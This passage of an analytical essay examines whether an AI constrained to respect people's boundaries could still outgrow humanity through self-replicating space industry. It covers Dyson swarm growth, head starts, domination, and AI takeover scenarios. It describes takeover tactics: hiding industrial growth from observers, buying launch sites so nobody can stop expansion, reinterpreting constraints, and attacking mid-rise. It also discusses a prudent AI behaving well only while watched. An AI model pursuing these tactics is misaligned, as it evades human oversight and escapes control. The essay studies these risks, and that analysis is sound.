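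A working boundary constraint would forbid the AI from blocking launches with debris, because the debris would destroy other people's satellites and rockets and could kill space station crews. The AI might still cause a runaway chain of collisions by accident if it launched huge numbers of satellites, so the constraint would have to limit that risk too. Moorhouse leaves open whether other methods, such as sabotaging launch sites or shooting down rockets from orbit, would block launches more effectively, but these would violate boundaries even more plainly.

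A constrained AI could still use lawful means to make it harder for others to follow. It could book every rocket for the next ten years, or persuade governments that self-copying machines are too dangerous for anyone else to launch. It could also reserve radio frequencies. The FCC sets deadlines partly to prevent this kind of hoarding, but SpaceX can meet its first deadline, seven years after approval, with a single satellite out of a million.

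These tactics might gain the AI a few years. Moorhouse points out that the AI might not need to block anyone, because whoever first gets an industry going in space could outgrow everyone else without interfering with them.

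## How fast industry in space could grow and what a head start is worth

An AI could start small and still outgrow everyone else if its industry in space mainly builds more industry. Solar collectors power mining machines, and factories turn the mined rock into more collectors, mining machines and factories, so each round starts with more power than the last.

The speed of this loop depends on how much of its output is reinvested. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) models a swarm that factories on Mars build and launch. Construction is quickest when 99% of the swarm's electricity goes into expanding it. At 30%, exponential growth begins only after 115 years, and at 10% it doesn't begin within 125 years. An AI with no other use for the electricity could reinvest nearly all of it, unlike a country whose voters wanted cheap power at home.

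### Dismantling Mercury

Armstrong and Sandberg estimated how long machines would need to turn Mercury into a Dyson swarm. They begin with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface and assume that:

- a third of the sunlight hitting the collectors becomes useful power on Mercury;
- a tenth of that power throws material into space, and the rest goes into processing it or is lost;
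- half of the material is suitable for collectors;
- turning material into collectors and placing them in orbit takes five years.

On these assumptions, Mercury is gone in 31 years and 85 days, and most of its mass leaves in the last four years.

A 100-tonne seed factory would have to double in mass 61 or 62 times, growing by a factor of 3.3 × 10¹⁸, to reach Mercury's mass of 3.3 × 10²³ kg. This would take about 5 years at one doubling a month, 62 years at one a year, and more than 300 years at one every five years.

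The plan finishes much sooner than 300 years because five years is the time it takes to make a collector, and the collectors already working can launch material for hundreds more in that time. One can check this by following a single square kilometre:

1. Sunlight at Mercury's distance delivers about 9,000 watts per square metre, or 9 billion watts in all.
2. A third of that is useful, and a tenth of the useful part lifts material, which leaves 300 million watts for lifting.
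3. Over five years, this comes to about 4.7 × 10¹⁶ joules.
4. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about 9 million joules, so the collectors launch 5.3 million tonnes.
5. Half of this becomes collectors weighing 3.9 kg per square metre, enough for about 670 square kilometres.

A plant that took five years to mature but left 670 offspring would multiply just as fast. If each five years counts as one batch, a little under six batches would cover the whole sphere around the Sun, 4.2 × 10¹⁶ square kilometres. That takes about 29 years, close to the published figure. The area doubles about 55 times, or roughly once every seven months. The plan also starts with more mass than the 100-tonne seed, since a square kilometre of these collectors would weigh 3,900 tonnes.

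By the same arithmetic, each collector needs less than three days to gather the energy to launch the material for its replacement, so nearly all the delay comes from processing and transport. If those steps took one year instead of five, Mercury would last only about eight years.

This counts only collectors, which makes the plan look better than it should. Armstrong and Sandberg include no time or material for building the diggers, launchers and factories, which would also have to multiply several hundredfold every five years. They argue that these details matter little, because exponential growth would finish the swarm in a few cycles as long as the loop works at all.

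Exponential growth also means that most of the material moves near the end. With a doubling every seven months, about 99% of it moves in the last four years. After 25 of the 31 years, the machines have taken only about a thousandth of the total. Someone who waited to object until Mercury looked noticeably smaller would have very little time left.

### The value of starting first

Suppose two industries both double every T years, and one starts L years before the other from a seed of the same size. The leader is then ahead by a factor of

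2^(L/T)

| Time per doubling | One-year lead | Five-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4,096 times | about 10¹⁸ times |
| 6 months | 4 times | 1,024 times |
| 1 year | 2 times | 32 times |
| 5 years | 1.15 times | 2 times |

A year's lead could therefore give almost no advantage or a nearly decisive one. In Metzger and colleagues' model, each set of lunar machines makes at most two new sets a year. At that maximum, the industry would double every seven or eight months and triple every year, so a developer with a year's lead would have three times as much industry as a rival growing at the same rate.

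Material near the Sun is limited, so the leader can use it up first. If it were unlimited, the follower would reach every size the leader had reached, later by the length of the head start. If the leader is R times the follower's size when the asteroid belt runs out, it holds R/(1 + R) of the belt. A lead of one doubling gives it two thirds, five doublings give it 97%, and ten give it 99.9%.

Forethought asks whether a country with 60% of world output could obtain more than 90% of the solar system's resources. If everyone starts at the same time and grows at the same rate, the country's share stays at 60%. To reach 90%, it needs a head start of about 2.6 doublings. An AI that starts with a thousandth of its rivals' resources needs a head start of ten doublings to match them, and about 13 to reach 90%.

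The lead becomes final only when the leader has occupied the supply. Suppose an AI holds a thousandth of the belt and is ten doublings ahead of its nearest rival, which holds about a millionth. People could still agree on how to divide the remaining 99.9%, but after ten more doublings none of it would be free.

Until then, a faster rival can also overtake the leader. Suppose the leader's industry doubles in mass every year and starts five years early, but the rival's takes 10% less time per doubling. Growing from 100 tonnes to Mercury's mass takes the leader about 61.5 years. The rival takes about 55.4 years, so it finishes about a year before the leader despite starting five years later. Over sixty doublings, a slightly better design can outweigh a lead of several years, and a rival might be able to copy the leader's design and improve on it.

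Nobody could keep doubling at this pace after filling the space around the Sun. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) calls the moment when energy demand equals the Sun's total output the "Dyson limit". To keep growing at the same rate, a civilisation would have to expand to new stars faster and faster, until its frontier was moving at the speed of light. The nearest star system is more than four light-years away, so a rival shut out of the solar system couldn't quickly recover by doubling somewhere else.

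### A race to surround the Sun

Some writers on space governance have modelled such a race, using asteroids instead of Mercury. In their model, the first mover has about 80 times its original collector area after four years of the loop and about 150 times after five. To match it, a rival starting at either point would need to multiply the leader's initial investment by the same factor. If the leader began with $500 million, the rival would need $40 billion after four years or $75 billion after five. Both multipliers imply that collector area doubles roughly every eight months. The calculation behind them is unpublished, and the estimate that a whole swarm would take 20 to 60 years to build is subjective.

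In one version of the race, a small head start leaves the leader with about five times the follower's energy near the end. The modellers fear that the leader could then destroy the follower with lasers or missiles. A boundary constraint would forbid such an attack, but it would not make it easier for the follower to catch up.

The leader could also lose its sunlight. A collector closer to the Sun shades those behind it, so each side has a reason to build further in. A swarm at half of Mercury's distance from the Sun also needs only a quarter of the area it would need at Mercury's distance to catch all the sunlight. But collectors get hotter closer in, so the race inward would favour the side with the most heat-resistant design, even if it started late. A flat sheet that absorbs all the light and radiates from both sides would settle at about 530 kelvin at Mercury's distance, 750 at half that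 distance and 1,680 at a tenth, which is not far below the melting point of iron. Whether a boundary constraint allows the shading depends on whether owning a collector includes a right to the light that would otherwise fall on it. If the constraint protects only the collector itself, an AI could lawfully block all the light to its rival's swarm.

Others might not notice the early growth. An AI could say its collectors were the power supply for an asteroid mine, which would be true at first. It could also turn thin collectors edge-on to Earth or work on the far side of the Sun. The modellers put only about a 20% chance on anyone hiding the growth, and then only for a short time. Developing the technology might also require a research programme larger than Apollo, which would be hard to hide. But secrecy would matter even if it lasted for only a few doublings.

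The same writers claim that 0.1% of a full swarm would generate 700 million times as much energy as Earth, which seems too low. *Review and Viability of a Dyson Swarm*, another version of the Mars study, puts world power use at 18.35 trillion watts in 2019 and the Sun's output at 3.85 × 10²⁶ watts. A thousandth of the Sun's output is therefore about 21 billion times world use. If the collectors turn a third of it into useful power, the factor is 7 billion, so the published number may be missing a zero. The higher figure strengthens the case for worrying about the early stages, since a swarm reaches 0.1% about ten doublings before it is complete.

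### Heat

Near the end of the Mercury plan, the collectors send a large part of the Sun's output to a planet less than 5,000 km across. Mirrors alone couldn't do this, because focused sunlight can't make anything hotter than the Sun's surface. Turning the light into electricity or microwaves first avoids that limit, but the power still becomes heat when the machines on Mercury use it.

*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a pseudonymous blog post, works out the consequences. A surface of area A at temperature T radiates at most

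P = σAT⁴

where σ is a constant of nature. If all the Sun's power ended up as heat on Mercury, the surface would have to reach about 97,000 kelvin to get rid of it. Machines that must stay solid therefore limit how much power the planet can take. The post assumes, generously, that half the power goes into lifting material. With this assumption, lifting the whole planet takes the following times once the surface has reached its limit:

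| Highest surface temperature | What happens around that temperature | Time to lift all of Mercury |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | Iron and rock stay solid | 13,600 years |
| 2,000 K | Iron and rock melt | 850 years |
| 3,000 K | Iron and rock boil | 170 years |
| 4,000 K | The most heat-resistant material melts | 53 years |

If only a tenth of the power went into lifting material, as Armstrong and Sandberg assume, and the rest became heat on the surface, all the times in the table would be nine times as long. The plan to dismantle Mercury in 31 years therefore seems to fail.

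This objection is much weaker against the swarm itself, which doesn't need the whole planet. Not counting struts, a complete sphere of the thin iron film that Armstrong and Sandberg expect would weigh about 0.1% as much as Mercury. Even if half the rock were useless, machines would have to lift only 0.2% of the planet. With a temperature limit of 2,000 kelvin, lifting that much would take about three years at the blog post's efficiency and 26 years at Armstrong and Sandberg's.

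The blog post also suggests mining asteroids, which can shed heat more easily because they are so spread out. Their gravity is also weaker, so lifting material takes less energy. But sunlight in the asteroid belt is about fifty times weaker than at Mercury, and moving material inwards can take years, so each doubling might take longer.

### Parts, chips and collisions

Power would not be enough for a factory that couldn't make its own parts. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) describes a fully robotic, independent factory as beyond current technology, and proposes one that people guide and supply with expensive equipment from Earth. After 10 to 12 doublings, it would be a settlement of tens of thousands of astronauts with millions of tons of structure and machinery. An AI might replace the astronauts, but it would still need the equipment from Earth.

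Even a small gap in what the factory can make would eventually stop the doubling. If 1% of a factory's mass, mostly chips, had to come from Earth, a 100-tonne seed on the Moon would need a million tonnes of imports to grow to 100 million tonnes, which takes twenty doublings. Landing those imports would mean lifting about four million tonnes into low Earth orbit, two thousand times the total launched worldwide in 2024. In the slower of Metzger and colleagues' two cases, lunar industry stays near 100 tonnes and grows exponentially only after it can make everything itself. Until then, an early start gives an AI experience and a place to work but no compounding lead.

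Recent engineering studies have not closed this gap. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) describes making a limited range of products in space as a credible project for the next few decades, but an unattended network would also have to renew its own precision equipment. The paper's benchmark for a first set of machines is 24.5 tonnes of parts a year. That falls to 2.24 tonnes if the printers work at a fifth of the expected speed, sunlight is available 40% of the time instead of 70%, and a fifth of the parts fail inspection. A set weighing 7.7 tonnes, like the first generation in Metzger and colleagues' plan, would then need almost three and a half years to print its own weight in parts, instead of less than four months. At the slower rate, 61.5 doublings would take about 210 years, compared with about 19 at the faster rate.

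Other studies assume a growth rate. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) imagines drones on the dwarf planet Ceres that start with a capacity of one tonne a year and double it annually. It allows them fifty years to make a carbon tether of 6 × 10¹⁸ kg. Fifty doublings fall short by a factor of about four or five, but two or three more years would make up the difference. The time required therefore depends much more on the doubling time than on the mass of the tether.

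Growth could also be limited by scarce elements, since the machines might need argon for their engines or a rare metal for their computers. If each tonne of factory needs one gram of a metal that makes up a billionth of the rock, the machines must process a thousand tonnes of rock for every tonne they build. The physicist Damon Binder, in Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth*, argues that scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier. Builders can also choose different designs. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) attributes the dominance of solar cells in space to historical accident, and mentions concentrating sunlight to drive electrons off a hot surface as an alternative. A factory using that method might not have to make solar cells, though it would still need computers.

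A finished swarm might also destroy itself through collisions. *Ground to Dust* (2025) examines chains of collisions in very large swarms and notes that collisions are harder to avoid when collectors are more numerous or larger. *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (2026) finds arrangements of orbiting reflectors that stay stable without active control, and suggests stacking the orbits in parallel so that fewer of them cross. Someone would have to plan all the orbits together, which is easier for one owner than for several rivals. A latecomer that must respect others' boundaries would also have a harder time, because it may not move through orbits where it might hit someone else's collectors.

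### Growth on Earth

Anyone who can build self-copying factories on an asteroid can probably build them on Earth too. Binder estimates that an economy with free labour could double about once a year, using input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. *The Industrial Explosion* reaches a similar figure for robot factories that use today's physical technology, and Forethought thinks later technology could shorten the doubling time to days or weeks. A commenter on the essay objects that a solar-powered factory can't copy itself faster than its panels supply the energy.

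Construction today is slower. Epoch AI's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up* reports that a new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months to build in China, or 6 to 9 at best, and more than two years in most Western countries.

If growth on Earth is this fast, a year's gap between rivals may never arise, because nobody with the technology would willingly wait that long. At one doubling a year, a company that waited a year would give up about as much growth as a rich country now achieves in thirty. A rival could also keep up by growing on Earth. If it grows 32-fold there while the leader grows 32-fold in space, it can then launch a seed 32 times as large as the leader's, provided it can afford the rockets. A 100-tonne seed would also start far behind industry on Earth. It would have to double about 24 times to weigh as much as the steel the world makes in a year, which is nearly two billion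 tonnes.

The world's 2019 power use could double about 13 times before it matched the sunlight reaching Earth, and about 44 times before it matched the Sun's whole output. A rival that doubled its energy use every year on Earth could therefore keep pace for little more than a decade before it also had to move into space. A weaker company might accept being poor on Earth for those years and invest everything in space, where it would meet little competition.

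A long gap is more likely if something other than technology holds the others back. A government might license one company's launch and refuse the rest, or most AIs might not want to expand. Countries might also agree to wait while they discuss how to share the asteroids. If one AI were already in space and not bound by the agreement, and its industry doubled every year, five years of talks would give it a 32-fold lead.

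## When a lead in resources becomes power over others

An AI whose industry is far larger than everyone else's doesn't gain power over anyone just by being rich. A hermit who struck gold but never left his mine would have no more say over his neighbours than before. To tell when an AI's wealth becomes power over people, we need to separate four things.

*Wealth* is what an agent controls. *Bargaining power* is its ability to get good terms, which depends on how well each side would do without a deal. Suppose an AI and humanity could produce 100 units by cooperating, but without a deal the AI would get 90 and people would get 4. A deal adds 6 units, and splitting that gain equally leaves the AI with 93 and people with 7. If the AI needed chips that only people could make, it might get only 10 without a deal. The gain would then be 86, and an equal split would leave the AI with 53 and people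 with 47, however much the AI owned at the start.

A decisive strategic advantage is the ability to take over the world, whether or not its holder does so. Discussions of AI often link it to a "hard takeoff", which *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016) describes as an AI quickly becoming too intelligent for people to control. An AI that used space resources to outgrow everyone else might gain the same advantage over decades. Domination means being subject to someone's unchecked power. It can be local, as when a landlord dominates a tenant, so it doesn't require a decisive strategic advantage.

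### The kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit explains domination with the example of a slave whose kind master never interferes with him. Pettit thinks freedom requires more than the absence of interference. In his view the slave is unfree because the master could interfere whenever he chose and nobody would stop him. The slave has to hope that the master stays kind, and has good reason to flatter him.

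An AI that could overrule humanity but doesn't is in much the same position as a slave's kind master. Its boundary constraint protects people, but if they can't enforce it, it protects them only in the way the master's kindness protects the slave. For Pettit, the people subject to a power must control the check on it, as they do with a court they can go to or an election they can win.

The comparison is weaker if the AI cannot drop its constraint. A dog trained not to bite still has the power to bite the postman, but a dog behind a locked fence does not. The AI's constraint could be like the training, if it limits only what the AI wants to do, or like the fence, if it limits what the AI is able to do.

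Many liberals reply that unused power violates nobody. The philosopher Matthew Kramer imagines a giant, stronger and cleverer than everyone in his community, who could easily make himself its tyrant. The giant hates the idea and goes to live alone in a cave. Kramer doesn't think the giant's existence makes the neighbours less free. On this view, people's freedom depends on how likely interference is. A cruel king's subjects are less free even on days when he leaves them alone, because he will probably interfere if they displease him.

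Critics of Pettit add that any large enough group of neighbours could overpower you if they worked together, so on his account nobody could ever be free. He can answer that neighbours have no joint power until they organise, but that answer doesn't work for the AI because its copies are already organised.

A boundary constraint fits the liberal view, since it forbids crossing a boundary but not having the ability to cross one. If Pettit is right, premise 7 is true as soon as the AI has unchecked power over people, whereas if Kramer is right, it also depends on how likely the AI is to use that power.

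### Outgrowing the world without attacking it

In his Forethought essay on outgrowing the world, Tom Davidson asks how a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage without acting aggressively or breaking any international norm. He calls the essay speculative and focuses on economic growth rather than war.

Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. If America's economy is eight times as large as Britain's and both grow at the same rate, it will still be eight times as large in a century. Davidson thinks this could change after artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in his argument automates mental and physical work. A country could then turn its output into more labour, which would produce more output, so the growth rate would keep rising. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

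In his simplest model, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. If Y₀ is its output at the start and k is a constant, its output after t years is

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

Suppose the leader's output starts at 2 and grows by 2% a year, while the follower's starts at 1 and grows by 1%.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 75% |
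| 45 | 20 | 1.82 | 92% |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 98% |
| 49.5 | 200 | 1.98 | 99% |

In year 50 the formula gives the leader infinite output, so it must break down before then. The argument still works if output is doubling every couple of years before that happens. Davidson thinks the best possible technology might allow output to double within weeks.

Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade with each other grow together. America produces about 25% of the world's output. If it tried to pull away alone, the countries producing the other 75% could form a trading bloc and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. He finds it plausible that the leader in AI would reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take America to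 about 70%. America and its allies together already produce more than half.

No country makes everything it needs, and chips especially depend on work done in many places. Davidson imagines that suddenly ending trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country with 60% of world output would still have 60%, and if its economy doubled every year, it would recover in less than two years. By threatening to stop trading, it might also win terms that let it outgrow the others without having to stop.

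A bloc that outgrew the rest of the world might set a precedent that endangers its own members. If 51 of 100 equal owners leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold the group together, or a government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

His separate argument about space concerns the sunlight that misses Earth, and it assumes there are enough raw materials to use it. Even if the leader took only a share proportional to its output, a temporary lead could become permanent. Suppose better technology gives a country 90% of world output. Once it reaches the limits of technology, other countries catch up and its share falls. But if it takes 90% of the solar system before then, it keeps those resources after the others catch up.

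Other countries might try to stop this if they expected the leader to dominate them. Davidson suggests that the leader might credibly commit to respecting their sovereignty. For an AI, a boundary constraint that everyone could verify would be this kind of commitment. It would make people less afraid of the AI's expansion, and so less likely to stop it while they still could.

### From a country to an AI

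An AI resembles a company more than a country, and Davidson considers companies in an appendix. A company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI. Before rivals caught up, it would also need to amass more productive physical capital than the rest of the world's roughly $400 trillion. If the company began with $1 trillion and had nine months, its capital would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson would bet against this right after AGI, when he expects capital to double about once a year. At that rate, the company would take almost nine years to pass $400 trillion, even if the rest of the world's capital didn't grow. He later added that the plan looks more plausible if AI has already improved its own software very rapidly.

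Some obstacles are smaller for an AI than for a country. A government that wants to keep its technology at home has to stop thousands of firms from selling it abroad, but copies of one AI can all refuse to sell. If the copies share their goals, they have little reason to split up like the 51 owners.

But an AI starts with only what its owner lets it use, without the land, army and recognised right to make laws that a country has. Davidson expects governments to have strong security reasons to intervene against a company whose factories could make weapons. His argument therefore applies to an AI only if the AI gets through the launch phase before governments object, or with the support of one of them.

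### Whether others could copy the leader

Davidson is least sure about technological diffusion, the spread of ideas from the leader to everyone else. Copying is easier than inventing, which is partly why Japan and China grew so fast in the twentieth century. As recent examples from AI, he notes that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 built on training methods from American companies, and that OpenAI's announcement of o1 made similar systems much easier to reproduce.

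He also thinks the leader's own companies would spread its technology, because most of the world's workers and factories are in other countries. An American AI company could earn a great deal by telling a German factory how to build better robots, which would then build the next generation in Germany. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world only with a large, coordinated effort to stop this spread. That effort might come from a small group that had seized power or from a bloc of allies that wanted to outgrow authoritarian countries.

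The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that technology would spread to rivals too slowly to matter, because spies and engineers work at human speed. If one country's technology advances a hundred times faster than normal, and its rivals still need a year to take a product apart and copy it, the copy will be obsolete by the time it appears. Spying would also get harder once no human knew the secrets.

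Davidson objected that rivals would also have AI, which could speed up their copying. Kokotajlo's case assumed that the rivals' AI was months behind. Davidson then granted that six months could be a huge gap while AI was improving itself, perhaps like having a thousand times as many researchers who also think four times as fast. But if software stopped improving while factories still needed years to multiply, rivals could get equally good AI and have time to catch up. Kokotajlo expects software improvement and factory growth to overlap, which would leave rivals much less time.

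In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo had earlier explained that a similar argument of his own confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. A company with 300 secret ideas is three years ahead of rivals who discover 100 a year. If general progress speeds up tenfold and the company still has only 300 secrets, its lead shrinks to less than four months. To stay three years ahead, it would have to make much of the progress itself. He guessed that a company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage.

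An AI with its own industry in the asteroid belt would be harder to copy than a company on Earth. It could do its research there without selling machines that a buyer could take apart, and it would have no other companies' factories to advise. But human suppliers and inspectors would have seen the seed factory before it left, so rivals would have their best chance to copy the design during the launch phase.

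### Whether distance protects anyone

Kokotajlo's prediction holds only if nobody attacks or blockades the leader, and Davidson leaves out war. While an AI depends on Earth, governments could seize its data centres. After it leaves Earth, their chances of stopping it depend partly on whether attack or defence has the advantage in space.

Military writers disagree about this even for today's satellites. Goodman's *Offensive Dominance in Space* argues that better weapons, more mobile spacecraft and better tracking all favour the attacker. Townsend's *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma* (2020) calls the belief that space favours attackers a misperception that pushes states into self-defeating policies and intensifies their rivalry.

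Over much greater distances, the case for defence is stronger. Rob Wiblin, of 80,000 Hours, describes an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge of a war between two neighbouring galaxies, in which each side uses the energy of all its stars within the limits of known physics. A laser gives no warning, but the attacker sees its targets where they were 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. It could still hit a star, but it would almost certainly miss a habitat that kept changing course at random.

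A projectile moving at nearly the speed of light can steer towards its target, but the defender can see it coming and only has to push it slightly off course, which takes far less energy than launching it did. Invasion ships have the worst prospects because they need to stop. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) points out that they can't rely on equipment at their destination to slow them down, so they have to carry braking fuel. The defender could also see their exhaust for thousands of years.

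People on Earth can't rely on this protection, because most of it comes from distance. If a projectile travels a distance d at speed v, the defender has at most d/v − d/c to respond after seeing the launch, where c is the speed of light. The table gives this time for projectiles travelling at 90% of the speed of light.

| Distance | Age of the attacker's information when a laser hits | Most warning of a projectile |
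|---|---|---|
| Nearest large galaxy | 5 million years | about 280,000 years |
| Nearest star system | 8.5 years | under 6 months |
| Sun to Earth | 17 minutes | 55 seconds |

Even a very incomplete Dyson swarm could be a terrible weapon if the AI that owned it could turn its power into a beam. A millionth of the Sun's output is about 2,000 times the sunlight that reaches Earth. Wiblin puts the energy needed to blow the Earth apart at about 10³² joules, which the Sun gives off in about three days, and killing everyone would take far less. The AI would also know where every city was going to be when the beam arrived. Wiblin himself warns that humanity is as vulnerable as it could be while it stays on a few predictable planets.

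A much weaker side can sometimes deter a stronger one, as small states with nuclear weapons do. People could deter an AI as long as they could destroy something it needed, but they could reach less and less of what it owned as its industry spread. Living in habitats scattered around the solar system would make humanity harder to destroy. Wiblin thinks humanity could almost certainly spread out this way within a thousand years, but that would be much too late if the AI's industry doubled every year.

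If defence has the advantage between stars, that helps whoever settles them first. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* argues that each star system could then govern itself without much fear of conquest, but that outsiders might be unable to stop a cruel civilisation from causing suffering on an enormous scale. Likewise, people might be unable to defeat an AI that had settled other stars, even if it remained a danger to them.

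A constrained AI would not use such weapons, but it might gain from threatening to. Someone could also use the threat of creating space debris as leverage, according to Forethought's study of debris. An AI's threat to drop an asteroid on a city would count as no more infiltration than a sales pitch under Critch's measure. A useful constraint therefore has to forbid threats to violate a boundary as well as the violations themselves. It would still let the AI threaten to stop selling medicine, unless the AI had promised to continue.

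### Defenders who stay on Earth

Other AIs might be unable to protect people from a hostile AI if they leave space unclaimed. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* considers defensive AIs that work for police forces, companies or governments and have no mandate to settle space. A hostile AI that escaped could use resources in space to build a laser with a beam wider than the Earth, or steer a huge meteorite towards us. The essay proposes that defenders must control enough resources to beat any weapon someone could build from the rest.

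One can put this more exactly. Let R be all the resources in the solar system and D the amount the defenders control. If they need f units to counter each unit an attacker uses, they are safe when

D ≥ f(R − D)

which means that their share of the total, D/R, is at least f/(1 + f). If defence and attack need equal resources, the defenders must hold half of everything. If defence needs only a hundredth as much, they must hold about 1%. Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's output. In a contest of energy, defenders who stayed on Earth would be safe only if defence needed two billion times less energy than attack.

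A commenter replied that large, thin structures in space are easy to wreck. A cheap projectile from Earth might destroy a giant laser, so AIs on Earth would win the early conflicts and lose their advantage only later. The essay's author tended to agree but answered that the hostile AI could build up strength further from Earth.

Striking early works against an AI that has shown it is hostile. It is much harder to justify against one that has only built solar collectors on its own asteroids, since defensive AIs with a boundary constraint are not allowed to destroy its property on suspicion. The defensive AIs could expand into space instead. That might protect people from the other AI, but people would then depend on the defensive AIs in the same way, unless they kept some control over them.

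### Buying what people own

An AI that never threatened anyone could still buy a large part of the Earth. Davidson asks whether the companies with the best AI could eventually buy most of the world's physical capital. Suppose an AI earns enough from selling energy, materials and inventions to spend $40 trillion a year, a tenth of the $400 trillion of productive capital he assumes. If each year it bought a tenth of what others still owned, it would own about 90% after 22 years. In practice, prices would rise as it bought, so it would have to spend more or buy more slowly.

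Each seller might get an excellent price. Someone who sold a farm in the first year could buy a factory with the money, but someone who sold in the twentieth year would find little to buy that the AI didn't already own. Nobody would have been cheated, but people would have given up their independence in a series of sales that each looked sensible. Kokotajlo compares the robot industries that a leading country might build abroad with the mines and railways that European colonisers built on other people's land, often through peaceful trade.

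The AI would also have a motive to buy the world's launch sites, because owning them would lawfully remove much of the risk that people would stop its expansion.

Governments could ban these purchases or tax them heavily, but an AI that owned newspapers, paid for election campaigns and employed half the voters might affect their willingness to do so. In his review, Kokotajlo pictures a company taking over the American government through lobbying and activism, helped by better technology, rather than fighting a war against it. A constraint that protects institutions should forbid bribing a minister, but it would be strange for it to forbid all lobbying, which most democracies allow.

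Governments would also find it hard to tax the source of the money. Davidson notes that Germany could tax what American companies produced on German soil, but no country has territory in the asteroid belt. Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, a state keeps jurisdiction over a spacecraft it has registered. It is unclear whether this extends to factories that the spacecraft's machines build out of asteroid rock. To collect the tax, the state would need the AI's cooperation or property on Earth to seize.

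### What would keep the constraint in force

All this assumes that the AI keeps obeying its constraint once nobody can enforce it. An AI might value people's boundaries for their own sake, or it might respect them only because it would otherwise be switched off. Both kinds of AI behave well while people can still enforce the constraint.

Tests may not be enough to distinguish an AI that sincerely values boundaries from one that is only being prudent. Suppose we think the two are equally likely, and that the prudent AI would slip once in 10,000 tests on average while the sincere one never would. If an AI passes 10,000 tests, the chance that it is sincere rises from 50% to about 73%. If the prudent AI would slip only once in a million tests, the same record raises the chance to just 50.2%. We would learn more from tests if the AI believed nobody was watching and it could get away with a violation,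 but a very capable AI would be hard to fool.

A prudent AI would be most dangerous partway through its rise. At the start, it would lose a fight. Much later, people could hardly harm it and would own a negligible share of the solar system's resources, so it would gain little by attacking. In between, it might be able to win, and it would have a reason to attack because people could still do it serious damage. Respecting boundaries throughout that period would be much better evidence of its sincerity than any test, but the evidence would come too late for people to act on. Even afterwards, an AI indifferent to people might take Earth's sunlight, as Yudkowsky has argued.

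The best reason to expect a sincerely held constraint to last is Omohundro's argument that an AI would try to keep its goals from changing. An AI that valued people's boundaries would want its copies and successors to value them too.

But the AI might keep the rule and change how it interprets it. A court can tell the AI what counts as consent only until the AI is strong enough to ignore the court. After that, the AI decides for itself. Locke thought that people who live within a government's territory tacitly consent to its laws. An AI that owned most of the Earth could similarly decide that people who stayed on its land had consented to whatever it did there, and it might sincerely believe that it had never violated a boundary.

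Copies of the AI could also diverge. Suppose a million of them decide independently, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance per year of dropping the constraint. The chance that at least one does so within a thousand years is about 63%. The others might stop it, but not if they all shared the same flaw.

Forethought faces this problem with its nightwatchmen, which would hold a decisive strategic advantage in every colony. It expects that among billions of galaxies, some colonies would inevitably go wrong as their cultures changed, so the nightwatchmen would need to be perfectly reliable. Forethought acknowledges that nobody can achieve this today, though backups, error correction and formally verified software might eventually make it possible. It also says it would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only a narrow set of rules. An AI that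 had outgrown humanity would hold similar power over people on Earth, and a boundary constraint doesn't require anyone to obtain such guarantees before the AI expands.

Several AIs of similar strength might enforce the constraint on one another if each had a reason to punish violations. People would be safer this way than under a single AI, though Pettit would still want people to control at least one of the enforcers. The arrangement would work only while the AIs stayed roughly equal, and a head start of a few years could end that equality.

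## Whether space is big enough for everyone

An AI with enormous power over people might never have a reason to use it if space contains more than anyone could want. Humanity now uses about 18 trillion watts, counting all the fuel it burns. If the Sun's output were divided equally among eight billion people, each person would get about 2,700 times that much. If an AI took 99.9% of the output and people divided the rest equally, each person would still get 2.7 times what all of humanity uses now. If the AI also took 99.9% of the asteroid belt, each person's share of the remainder would be 300,000 tonnes of rock and metal.

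Earth is also a poor site for a very large industry, because its gravity makes everything hard to lift and its air and oceans would warm as the industry grew. An AI that wanted to keep growing would eventually have to leave. In *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, a podcast host asks Yudkowsky why an AI couldn't just take off for somewhere more interesting and leave us alone.

People who give this reply claim both that an AI with so much elsewhere would have no reason to disturb Earth and that, however much it took, enough would remain for people who came later. Either could be true without the other. An AI could take everything except Earth, or it could darken Earth while distant galaxies stayed free for anyone who escaped.

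### The man with $170 billion

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky accepts that Earth is tiny but denies that this protects it. Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun and left a gap for us would lose only that fraction of the energy. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77, which is the same fraction of his wealth. Arnault could easily afford it but won't give you the money unless he wants to, and an AI would likewise have to want to spare us the sunlight.

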